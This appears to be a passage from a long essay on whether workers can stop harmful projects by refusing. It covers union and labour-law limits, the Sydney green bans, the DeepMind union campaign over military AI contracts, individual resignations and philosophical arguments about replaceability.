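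Most American union contracts let an employer dismiss a worker only for "just cause". A dismissed member can take the case to an outside arbitrator, who can order the employer to rehire them. Engineers without a union contract usually have neither protection.

Some unions have also controlled who could replace a worker who refused. In a *closed shop*, the employer may hire only union members. A newcomer who takes a job the union has banned can lose their membership, and with it the chance to work anywhere the rule applies. Membership therefore works much like a licence issued by the union.

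### What the law allows

Unions have lost several of these powers in the two countries where most of the protests at technology companies have taken place.

| Power | United States | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed shop | Illegal since 1947 | Illegal since 1990 to refuse someone a job for not belonging to a union |
| Keeping replacements out during a strike | Employers may replace strikers permanently if the strike is over pay or conditions | Employers may hire replacements themselves, but agencies may not supply staff to cover for strikers |
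| Striking over politics | Usually no protection if the employer has no control over the issue | No protection unless the dispute is mainly about the strikers' own employment |
| Striking to put pressure on another company | Illegal in most cases since 1947 | No protection since 1990 |

A 1938 Supreme Court decision set the American rule on replacing strikers. An employer can't fire people for striking over pay, but it can give their jobs to others and doesn't have to take the strikers back until a job opens up. A worker with a mortgage may see little difference between being replaced and being fired.

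Even scarce skills don't guarantee that a strike will succeed. In August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike, which is illegal for federal employees, and President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who hadn't joined the strike kept most flights running, though the government cut schedules and needed years to rebuild the workforce.

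Refusing only the objectionable part of a job can be riskier than walking out. American labour law generally doesn't protect employees who refuse particular assignments while being paid for the rest of their work. Engineers who keep maintaining an email service but refuse to work on a drone contract can therefore lose their jobs even if they act as a group.

A union can also break the law by refusing to serve a customer. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the main union of dockworkers on the American east coast refused to handle Soviet cargo. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this was an illegal boycott, because it hurt American companies that had no dispute with the dockworkers. The court found no exception for the union's purely political motive. A technology union that boycotted a private customer over its conduct could face the same claim.

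In Britain, an employer can sue a union over an unlawful strike. Employees on a lawful strike used to lose much of their protection against dismissal after twelve weeks, but Parliament removed that limit in early 2026.

### The green bans

The New South Wales branch of the Builders Labourers Federation blocked more than 40 developments in Sydney between 1971 and 1975, in what is probably the most successful campaign of ethical refusal by any union. Its members demolished old buildings, dug foundations, poured concrete and put up scaffolding. Jack Mundey, the branch secretary and a communist, thought workers should have a say in what they built.

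The first ban began with thirteen women in Hunters Hill, a well-off suburb. They wanted to save Kelly's Bush, about five hectares of woodland, from the developer A.V. Jennings, which planned to build expensive houses there. They had lobbied politicians without success. The union asked the women to show that their neighbours agreed with them, and 600 people came to a public meeting. The union then told its members not to work on the site.

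Jennings said it would use non-union labour. Labourers on a Jennings office block in North Sydney replied that the block would stay half-finished for good if the company felled a single tree at Kelly's Bush. Jennings gave up, and Kelly's Bush is still a public reserve.

These labourers were risky to replace, even though their skills were not especially rare and the measures used earlier would class them as easy to replace. A contractor who brought outsiders onto a banned site risked a stoppage on every other site it ran, and each week of delay was expensive during a building boom. Few large sites in central Sydney operated without union members. Crane and bulldozer drivers, who had their own union, supported many of the bans.

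The labourers had also shown that they would destroy strikebreakers' work. During a five-week strike over pay in 1970, groups of members went from site to site and knocked down walls that replacements had built. The union's hold on the industry came partly from intimidation, which complicates admiration for the green bans.

Members lost little by refusing a banned job while there was plenty of other building to do. The union imposed bans only when local people asked for them, so it had allies outside the industry and could answer the accusation that labourers were running the city. In October 1973 the authority redeveloping The Rocks, Sydney's oldest district, tried to use non-union workers to demolish buildings. Residents and union members occupied the site, and police arrested dozens of them, including Mundey.

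The bans kept office towers out of most of The Rocks and a sports stadium out of Centennial Park. They also stopped a car park for the Sydney Opera House that would have damaged old fig trees near the Botanic Gardens. In Woolloomooloo, an inner-city district where developers wanted high-rise offices, governments eventually agreed to build public housing. By common estimates, the bans held up projects then worth more than A$3 billion.

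The campaign ended when employers turned the union's control of hiring against it. Norm Gallagher, the federation's national leader, opposed the New South Wales leaders and set up a rival branch in Sydney in October 1974. The builders' association agreed that its members would hire only people who joined Gallagher's branch. Labourers loyal to Mundey could not get work, and in March 1975 the old leaders told them to give in. Gallagher expelled those leaders and lifted most of the bans.

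Much of what the bans had protected survived. The property market had slumped in 1974, so some developers no longer had the money to build. The state passed a heritage law in 1977 and a planning law in 1979 that gave residents a formal way to object. A three-year delay had been enough in many places, but it might not have been if the boom had continued.

The law did little to stop the bans at the time. Australian courts could fine unions for striking, but governments had largely stopped using that power after 1969, when the jailing of a union leader over unpaid fines set off huge strikes. In 1977 the federal parliament outlawed most boycotts of this kind.

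### Engines for the Chilean air force

A refusal at a Scottish factory lasted even longer. In March 1974 Bob Fulton, an engine inspector at Rolls-Royce in East Kilbride, recognised that a jet engine on his line came from a Chilean air force Hawker Hunter. Hunters had bombed the presidential palace in Santiago during General Pinochet's coup six months earlier. Fulton refused to pass the engine, and his union backed him.

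Managers could have disciplined one inspector and given the work to another, but the whole workforce had refused it. Fulton kept his job, and the Chilean engines stayed at the factory for more than four years, much of that time in crates outdoors, until lorries took them away one night in August 1978. The refusal left the air force without those engines for years, though Chile went on flying Hunters into the 1990s.

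### The Alphabet Workers Union

The Alphabet Workers Union, the technology union best known for its ethical aims, has much less power over its employer. About 230 people launched it in January 2021. In its mission statement, quoted in The Conversation, the union accepts responsibility for the technology its members make and promises to work with those affected "to ensure that it serves the public good".

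An American union gains the right to bargain by winning majority support in a *bargaining unit*, the group of employees it wants to represent. The Alphabet Workers Union started as a *minority union*, which people can join without such a majority. It therefore could not make the company negotiate, as Reuters reported at the launch in *Google workers form small union, eyeing more protests over working conditions*. By 2023 it had roughly 1,400 members, equivalent to less than 1 per cent of Alphabet's workforce.

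A few small groups in the union, mostly employees of Google's contractors, have since won bargaining rights. The first were Kansas City retail staff for Google Fiber, an internet service. They voted 9 to 1 for the union in March 2022, and the official petition named their employer as the contractor BDS Connected Solutions, not Google, according to Fortune (2022).

In December 2024 a team that writes Google's help pages through the contractor Accenture became the first of the union's groups to win a contract. When the team negotiated a second one, Google refused to take part. The National Labor Relations Board found this refusal illegal in April 2026, according to CWA's *Alphabet Workers Applaud NLRB's Decision to Hold Google Accountable*. One of the writers said they wanted a say in their benefits and working conditions.

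Contractors are also among the workers Google can most easily do without. In April 2023, a Texas team that worked on YouTube Music for the contractor Cognizant voted 41 to 0 to join the union. Ten months later Google let the contract end, and about 40 people lost their jobs. The engineers and researchers whose absence would hurt Google most still have no right to bargain in the United States.

### The recognition campaign at Google DeepMind

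DeepMind researchers in London are trying to win that right, and their campaign began with ethical concerns. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in early May 2026, after Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon, DeepMind staff who already belonged to the Communication Workers Union voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition. The rest of the staff had not yet voted.

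The union members wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli militaries and to restore the promise about weapons and surveillance it had deleted in 2025. They also asked for an independent ethics body and for employees to have the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. The campaign's plans included "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on products such as Gemini, Google's main AI model.

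Google turned down the request on 19 May but offered talks through ACAS, the public conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). British rules allow 20 working days for such talks, and the parties can extend that period. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that the unions can ask the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body, to impose recognition if the talks fail.

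*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that by 1 December the staff were about to vote on whether the unions would negotiate for about 1,200 London employees. The vote would pass if more people voted yes than no. The organisers hoped over half of the office would take part.

Winning the vote would not oblige Google to discuss weapons. AFP's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* reported that when the company refused recognition in May, it described the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday". Those are the subjects British law guarantees when the committee imposes recognition. Steinhorn writes that managers now argue staff may not negotiate over which contracts the company takes. Google could agree to bargain over more subjects, but the unions would have to persuade or pressure it.

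An individual right to refuse military work might be easier to win than a ban, because it concerns an employee's own duties. For the same reason, the unions would probably have a better chance of defending a strike for that right in court. The right would protect the jobs and consciences of people who refused, but it would do much less than a ban to stop a project. If a military system needed 100 of the 1,200 London staff, Google could still fill every post after 1,100 people had refused.

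The two anonymous employees Steinhorn interviewed believe the researchers have unusual leverage because their skills are scarce and Google worries about losing them. Both employees support the union, but the pay that laboratories offer top researchers suggests they are right about scarcity. They want to organise now partly because Google may later claim that automation can replace researchers too.

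### What organisers have won

*The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 44 people who had organised technology workers at 28 American workplaces. They included engineers, customer support staff, warehouse workers and full-time union employees. Many wanted to resist their companies' part in war, policing and climate change. One had labelled data that may have helped to train AI weapons, and said nobody had asked permission to use the work that way.

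Most campaigns nevertheless put pay and job security first, especially those led by people in insecure jobs. Interviewees listed victories such as higher salaries, better health care, more paid leave and stronger protection against discrimination and intrusive monitoring. They did not list any case where a company dropped a weapons contract or workers won the right to refuse work on one. Interviewees valued what they had learned about organising at least as much as these gains, and one thought the 2018 walkouts at Google had mattered mainly because they inspired people elsewhere to unionise.

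Several unions disappeared before they could win much. At one company, management offered everyone a buyout after a round of layoffs, and most of the staff took it, including the remaining organisers. In other cases, a new owner treated the company's staff as new hires so it did not have to recognise their union. Sum and colleagues recruited people through personal contacts and activist networks, and three of the four researchers had worked on union campaigns. They also left out findings that employers might use against unions. Their sample probably leans towards people who care about ethics, which makes the absence of ethical victories more notable.

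### Why few unions could stop a project today

The builders labourers could close almost any large site in Sydney, but few technology unions could close an office. Steinhorn cites official figures showing that only 3.7 per cent of Americans in computing and mathematical occupations belong to a union. In October 2026, KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* reported that Silicon Valley's office workers have largely stayed outside the labour movement, though AI and the government's immigration raids are giving some of them reasons to join. In Britain, staff at Rockstar voted against a union recognition deal in late November, days after the company released Grand Theft Auto VI, according to Kerr (2026), in *Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal*.

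Members may also disagree about what is wrong. In the field of 20 specialists, each with a 30 per cent chance of refusing, separate refusals stop the project 58 per cent of the time. A majority vote to refuse among the same people would pass less than 2 per cent of the time. The minority could still refuse, but without strike pay or the union's protection. Unite, the second union in the DeepMind campaign, also represents many workers in British arms factories, who have good reason to vote for more military orders.

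Fear of losing a job brings more workers together than ethical objections do. *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that union leaders delivered the workers' petition in July 2026. More than 600 had signed the spring letter against classified work for the Pentagon, according to Nolan. The gap may be due as much to differences between the two campaigns as to what people care about, since the 2018 letter against Project Maven drew over 4,000 names. But Prospect, a rival union that gained access to Google's British offices in November, is recruiting among more than 7,000 staff by promising a say over pay, flexible working and the introduction of AI at work (Stan, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, 2026). A larger union built on those issues would give ethical objectors more colleagues to call on, though they would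 also have more people to convince.

Employers can move the work elsewhere. After Google contractors at HCL in Pittsburgh voted to unionise in 2019, labour board officials accused HCL of moving some of their work to Poland. American law keeps staff in other countries out of a bargaining unit. One organiser told Sum and colleagues that managers had used this rule to portray the union as hostile to foreign colleagues, and that this helped to defeat it. The Alphabet Workers Union admits only people in the United States and Canada. A strike at DeepMind in London would leave Google's researchers in California at work. And if a union stopped all of Google's military projects, the Pentagon could still turn to its other suppliers, whose engineers mostly have no union.

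### Unions compared with licensing

A union agreement covers everyone in the bargaining unit, including people who voted against it and people the company hires later. A licence also covers the staff of rival firms, so it works better against a customer who can switch firms. Some interviewees wanted technology workers to copy Hollywood, where one union bargains with all the major studios. When the Writers Guild of America struck in 2023, it warned non-members that they could never join if they wrote for those studios during the strike, so anyone who replaced a striker risked losing the chance of a Hollywood writing career. After 148 days the writers won a contract that, among other things, stops studios from making them use AI.

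An established union can act much faster than a licensing board. The builders labourers banned work at Kelly's Bush within weeks, whereas the American medical rule against taking part in executions carried no serious penalty for anaesthesiologists for thirty years. But establishing a union is slow. Half of the bargaining units that private-sector workers in California formed in 2024 still had no contract by the spring of 2026, according to UCLA IRLE's *State of the Unions 2025* (2026). In Britain, the Wikimedia Foundation's staff and their formal employer could not agree on who belonged in the unit, so the dispute went to arbitration, with a hearing set for 29 October, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). Creating a licence for AI engineers would probably take even longer, since Congress would have to pass a law first.

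In licensed professions, a board or legislature decides what counts as wrong, and states that wanted doctors at executions have overruled medical boards. Union members can vote to refuse work that the government approves of and even pays for, but they can just as easily vote to keep doing it. The Sydney labourers would refuse work only if residents asked them to first. No law required this condition, and people who wanted the houses at Kelly's Bush had no vote in the union.

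Airline pilots have both kinds of protection. An American captain has the legal authority to refuse to take off in an unsafe aircraft, the licensing rules also bind any replacement, and at most large airlines a union will defend a captain who refuses. But pilots broadly agree on what makes an aircraft unsafe, while AI engineers have no such agreement about working for the military.

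## What one person's refusal can and cannot do

Few technology workers have a union that could call a strike or a licence that would hold their replacement to the same rules. Someone who objects to a project usually has to decide alone whether to refuse, and a manager may well tell them that someone else will do the work anyway.

### Whether someone else will

Chiodo teaches mathematics students at Cambridge to tell that manager that someone else only *might* do the work. Few people have mathematical training, so a handful of refusals may leave a job undone. A new team also struggles to take over technical work if nobody from the old team stays to explain it. A delay can be almost as good as a cancellation when the work is useful only for a while. A spy agency can't exploit a security flaw once somebody fixes it, and a new government may not want the surveillance system that the last one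 ordered.

The manager's claim is that someone else will do the work if this worker refuses. Chiodo also argues that, as a matter of logic, this amounts to saying that the worker will do it if everybody else refuses, which is absurd. The rewording exposes the assumption that somebody is certain to do the work, but it doesn't show that the assumption is false. In everyday speech, people can sensibly accept one of these statements and reject the other. For example, a manager may be right to expect that the team will still meet its deadline if Anna leaves, but if the team misses it, nobody should conclude that Anna must have stayed. Logic can't establish how likely a replacement is, because that depends on the labour market.

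Suppose a refusal delays the work by three months because the employer needs that long to replace the worker, and the customer can use the work only within the next six months. If the work is useful from the first day, such as monitoring a group of protesters, the customer gets three months of it instead of six. If an engineer must first spend four months building something, the refusal prevents all use, because the replacement finishes in the seventh month.

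| How long the customer can use the work | Time needed to build it | Months of use without a refusal | Months of use after a refusal | Share prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | None | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 6 months | 2 months | 4 | 1 | 75% |
| 6 months | 4 months | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 years | 4 months | 56 | 53 | 5% |

Often nobody knows how long the customer will want the work. If there is a 2 per cent chance each month that the customer cancels, and replacing the worker who refused takes three months, there is about a 6 per cent chance that the customer cancels before the replacement starts.

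A large firm can weaken all of these arguments. Mathematicians are rare, but a company like Google recruits from the whole world and needs to fill only its own posts. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes a report that a current Google DeepMind employee told the BBC that people early in their careers could replace those who leave. A beginner can't do a leading researcher's job, but the firm can promote someone who can and give the beginner that person's old job.

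Handover is also easier at a large software company. A second engineer normally reviews each change to the code, and the company keeps every earlier version, so more than one person understands most of the code. AI systems can explain much of the undocumented code. An engineer who works through a three-month notice period and trains a successor may cause no delay. Chiodo's argument about handover works best for a small team, or for research that depends on what a few people know and have never written down.

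To measure how replaceable employees are, the economists Simon Jäger and Jörg Heining studied about 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers in small German firms. The pay of the remaining staff rose and stayed higher for several years, which should not have happened if the firms could have hired perfect substitutes at once. This was particularly so where few people outside the firm had the same specialised skills. So employers do find it hard to replace people, but a firm with twenty employees has fewer people it can move into a vacant job than Google has.

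The customer may also need the work for so long that a delay doesn't matter. The Pentagon wants AI for years to come, which puts its contracts in the bottom row of the table. Chiodo's examples of short-lived work are realistic, but a refuser has to know that their own work is short-lived.

He advises students to prepare long before they face such a choice. They can save money, join a union, and agree with colleagues on what the team will not build. In one version of the agreement, the whole team would drop a task if any member objected to it. This would turn one refusal into many, though a manager could still give the task to another team.

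### What a replacement does not undo

Even when the firm fills the post within a week, the person who left may have made a difference, because the new engineer may do worse work. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang found that after 112 eminent life scientists died unexpectedly, their co-authors published 5 to 8 per cent less, adjusted for quality, and the decline lasted. Few engineers matter that much to their colleagues. Worse work may also do more harm, since careless targeting software might kill more bystanders. One anaesthesiologist who defended doctors' presence at executions had the same worry.

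Better evidence shows that a single employee can matter by giving information to the public or to regulators. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies and found that employees had exposed about 17 per cent of them, compared with 7 per cent for the government's financial regulator. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a replaceable contractor for the National Security Agency, gave journalists documents showing that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Replacing him could not make the information secret again. Congress ended the programme two years later, while Snowden, facing criminal charges, remained in Russia. But he had the information only because he had taken the job, and someone who keeps a pledge by never applying has much less to reveal.

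A refusal can also influence colleagues, and Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience suggest that the effect can be large. In the first one, which Chiodo describes to his students, an experimenter told 40 men to give a stranger what they thought were increasingly strong electric shocks, and 26 went all the way to 450 volts. In a later version, two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused partway through, and only four of 40 participants continued to the end. In another, the participant did a supporting task while someone else gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 continued to the end. Most engineers on a weapons project are closer to that last group, because somebody else will fire the weapon.

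These experiments probably overstate what a resignation can do. Some participants may have suspected that the shocks were fake. Those who saw others refuse were also in the same room as them and had to decide immediately, whereas most employees learn of a resignation by email after the person has left.

Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up trying to build one. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave on grounds of conscience, and the project still tested a bomb the following July. His influence came later, over decades. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with them in 1995. Leaving the project gave him moral authority, but he might have done much the same if he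 had stayed. Leo Szilard, who worked on the bomb until the war ended, also became a prominent campaigner for arms control.

There is less evidence that refusals make it harder for a firm to recruit. In the job-search survey described earlier, computer science students ranked ethics last among six considerations. No public data show whether DeepMind has attracted fewer applicants since its staff began resigning over military work. If the resignations deter only applicants who would object to such work, the firm may end up with a workforce less likely to protest. The anonymous employee who spoke to the BBC thought the departures might become "a changing of the guard".

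### Alex Turner's attempt to stop the Pentagon agreement

Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who tried to stop Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon, first set out to stop the company from selling cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security. He began in January 2026, after federal officers killed two people during an immigration crackdown. The Pentagon agreement soon became his main concern.

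Turner reasoned that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers left, but that a few people who were hard to replace could change the chief executive's mind. He thought one might be enough, and chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini project. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons, as had DeepMind and its chief executive at the time, Demis Hassabis.

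Turner also thought managers could break up a larger group. If several senior people threatened to leave, Google could offer some of them a $15 million bonus to stay, and the others would lose confidence. Chiodo similarly warns his students that dismissal costs a worker at most a salary, while there is no limit to what an employer can offer to get the worker to agree.

About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition to Dean within a day or two. In March Turner also encouraged Dean to sign the legal brief supporting Anthropic, and recruited eight of the 18 people from DeepMind who signed it.

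Turner then wrote a 25-page proposal on government contracts. It ruled out some uses, such as choosing targets without human control, and called for a seven-member body to review contracts. The body could delay a deal by no more than ten days, but if Google's leaders overruled it, all the AI staff would learn of this in a yearly report. Over lunch on 17 March, Turner suggested that Dean lead it, but Dean did not take up the idea. In April Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff assess the proposal. Some of their junior colleagues discussed it with him, but the senior staff never gave him a verdict.

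Google signed the Pentagon deal anyway, and Turner learned of it from a group chat. "I spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this," he wrote in a public post quoted by Fortune (2026). In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner says he left on 9 June and has not joined another AI company.

His campaign may have caused some delay. On 18 March The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had withdrawn from Project Maven, and that Google employees' signatures on the Anthropic brief had added to their concern. Google still reached its agreement within six weeks. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether it would have come sooner without the brief. But the report suggests that the Maven protest still made Google a less trusted supplier eight years later.

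Turner believes Dean could have stopped the deal. The contract has no binding limits, and Turner thinks a threat to resign would have won at least some, so he guesses that Dean never made one. But that inference assumes the threat would have worked, which is the point in doubt. Turner also accepts that the Pentagon would have refused his terms and that xAI, a rival company, would still have supplied its models. He hoped that a refusal by Google would encourage other companies to resist.

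Dean left Google in August. Turner added a note to his essay saying that Dean had now honoured his pledge, but that no public information linked his departure to the Pentagon. Dean may have had other reasons to leave. Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive on the day Dean left, during a difficult period for the laboratory. Dean left three months after Google signed, so his departure can't show what a threat to leave would have achieved before the signing.

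When Turner published his essay in July, he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a Google director responsible for Android security. In June, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that Mayrhofer considered the decision "unavoidable". He was apparently going to work out his notice until August, giving Google about two months to arrange a handover.

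### Sofia Liguori's resignation

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. She had no military work to refuse, so her departure took no labour away from the Pentagon or the Israeli military, even if Google never fills her post. She felt that her project helped the company look good, and called it "building the nice face of the devil" in an interview for *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026).

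Liguori knew nothing about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel, when she joined in 2023. She learned more about it during maternity leave, and after returning in August 2025 she wrote to her team urging them to act. A senior manager turned down her request to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting. She began posting news articles on internal channels, and says the company deleted those that contained the word "genocide". In April 2026 she signed the letter against classified work. Biddle reports that Liguori stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, and used up her sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October.

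Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher at DeepMind, had resigned earlier that month. He told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon used its AI and could see little of that use.

Liguori's contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life, but she spoke to the BBC anyway. The two October resignations led colleagues in Britain to check whether their own contracts had the same clause, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion about it, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026).

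Google first said that new employees would no longer face such restrictions after leaving, but it left existing contracts unchanged. Breese reports that by 6 November, 17 days after Liguori resigned, an executive had told staff in Britain that Google would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised the company.

Google's promise not to enforce the clause is the clearest result of the resignations. It lowers the legal risk for the next person who wants to leave and explain why, so it may make future refusals more effective. But Google made the promise to its British staff, and promising not to enforce a clause is weaker than deleting it. The resignations were also not the only pressure on Google. Current employees were protesting, a major newspaper had covered the story, and people already doubted that Google could enforce the clause in court.

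Nothing reported since then suggests that Google has changed its military contracts. Outsiders don't know whether it has filled the vacant posts or whether any military project slowed, and they can't count the people who left quietly for the same reason. One anonymous employee told the BBC that many who felt strongly had gone, but people leave a company for several reasons, and the clause discouraged them from naming this one.

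### Whether replacement makes taking part acceptable

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he can't find work, and his wife has to support him and their small children. An older colleague offers to get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague points out that the research will continue without him, and that the job will otherwise go to a man without scruples who would pursue the research more zealously.

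A utilitarian, who judges acts by their results, would tell George to take the job because his family would have an income and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams doubted that this was right. He argued that people have a special responsibility for their own actions that they don't have for everything they could have prevented others from doing. George has built his life around certain commitments, and his opposition to these weapons is one of them. If he must drop it whenever someone else's eagerness changes which choice has the best results, Williams thought, he loses his integrity, because his actions no longer come from his own convictions.

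Williams thought integrity can be outweighed. In another of his examples, a traveller called Jim can save 19 of 20 prisoners by shooting one of them, and if he refuses, a soldier will shoot all 20. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot. So even on Williams's view, a person may have to do something terrible if enough people would die because they refused.

An obvious objection is that the lives of the people the weapons would kill matter more than George's integrity. Jonathan Glover, who was more sympathetic to judging acts by their results, examined the excuse in his 1975 article "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He thought people used it far too readily. They often overlook side effects, such as the example they set for others, and they treat very small harms as nothing.

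Glover used a thought experiment to show what is wrong with ignoring small harms. A hundred armed bandits rob 100 villagers of their lunch, each bandit stealing one bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say that he harmed nobody, yet the villagers again have no lunch. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of a noticeable one.

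The example of bandits who each steal one bean from every villager's plate is a good answer to an engineer who says that one small component of a targeting system can't matter, but not to one who says that somebody else would have written the same component. If a spare bandit were ready to replace anyone who refused, the villagers' lunch would be stolen whatever each bandit did.

Derek Parfit came closer to answering the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, since the other's bullet would have killed him anyway. Parfit argued that each can still have acted wrongly, because together they killed a man who would have lived if both had held their fire.

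This principle applies well to the contractor who needs eight engineers and has ten. No one engineer's refusal stops the database, but three refusals would, so the engineers can't each escape blame by pointing to the others. The principle is less helpful when many replacements are available. If a contractor's eight engineers all walk out and it hires eight more within a month, their refusal only delays the work by a month. To say that the original eight made a difference together, we would have to include in the group the people waiting to replace them, who have not yet done anything.

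Another answer is that a person can be to blame for an act even if someone else would have done it. A burglar who empties an unlocked house has committed the burglary, even if a second burglar was about to do the same. In the same way, an engineer who builds a deportation database is responsible for building it, even if other engineers were available to do the work.

On this view, replacement removes one reason to refuse, which is to protect the people in the database. The engineer still has reasons not to do the harm personally and not to profit from it. The people who refused the harmful job in the gun experiment seem to have acted on these reasons.

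People who sign a pledge have also made a promise that others may have relied on. Turner argues that when signers stay at a company that crosses their line, governments and employers learn to take the next pledge less seriously. A replacement can't repair that damage. He thinks signers in this position should explain publicly how staying fits the pledge, say that they no longer stand by it, or leave.

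### Staying or leaving

When someone else would do the work anyway, the remaining reasons to refuse are reasons not to take part in the harm oneself, and a person might do more good by taking part. George could take the job and work slowly. Suppose he would do one unit of harmful research a year and the keener man one and a half, and the laboratory would need three months to bring the other man in. Over six months, George would do 0.5 units and his replacement about 0.38, so George should refuse. Over two years, George would do 2 units and his replacement about 2.6, so he should take the job. The amounts are equal at nine months.

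If the replacement is no keener than George, refusing is always better by this measure, because it delays the work and the replacement then does it no faster than George would have. The argument for staying therefore depends on a real difference between the two people. The gun experiment provides some evidence of one, because honest participants who took a job paid to reduce its harm more often than the liars did. But George's reluctance would also have to keep affecting his work and not just his feelings, since many of Milgram's participants were visibly distressed and still kept giving the shocks.

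Oskar Schindler is the most famous example of someone who did good by staying in a harmful business. In the last months of the Second World War, he protected more than a thousand Jewish workers at his munitions factory in Brünnlitz, which produced hardly any usable ammunition. He could do this because he ran the factory. An engineer whose colleagues check every change to the code has little chance to do anything similar, and trying would mean deceiving an employer and perhaps breaking the law.

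More often, people stay because they hope to influence decisions. James Thomson worked on Asian policy in the American government until 1966. In 1968, he described how officials who doubted the Vietnam War had helped to continue it by keeping quiet on one issue to preserve their influence on the next. He called this the "effectiveness trap". George Ball, the best-known doubter, did speak up, and his colleagues regularly invited him to. They felt they had given the other side a hearing, and then they escalated the war.

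Turner makes much the same criticism of Hassabis, who told his biographer that he wanted a seat at the table when safety decisions were made. Hassabis had that seat when Google negotiated with the Pentagon, and the contract still contained no binding limits. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse in ways an outsider could not see. He also notes that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. People inside the company may therefore have stopped a specific weapons project, though they won no binding limits on the much broader Pentagon agreement.

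Turner concludes that society can't rely on people with strong ethics standing firm, and wants binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws. Until those exist, an employee can at least set a date to leave if arguing from inside hasn't worked by then. Staying first keeps both options open, because someone who resigns can rarely come back. But a threat to resign is most useful while the company is still deciding, and Turner and Liguori both left after Google had signed.
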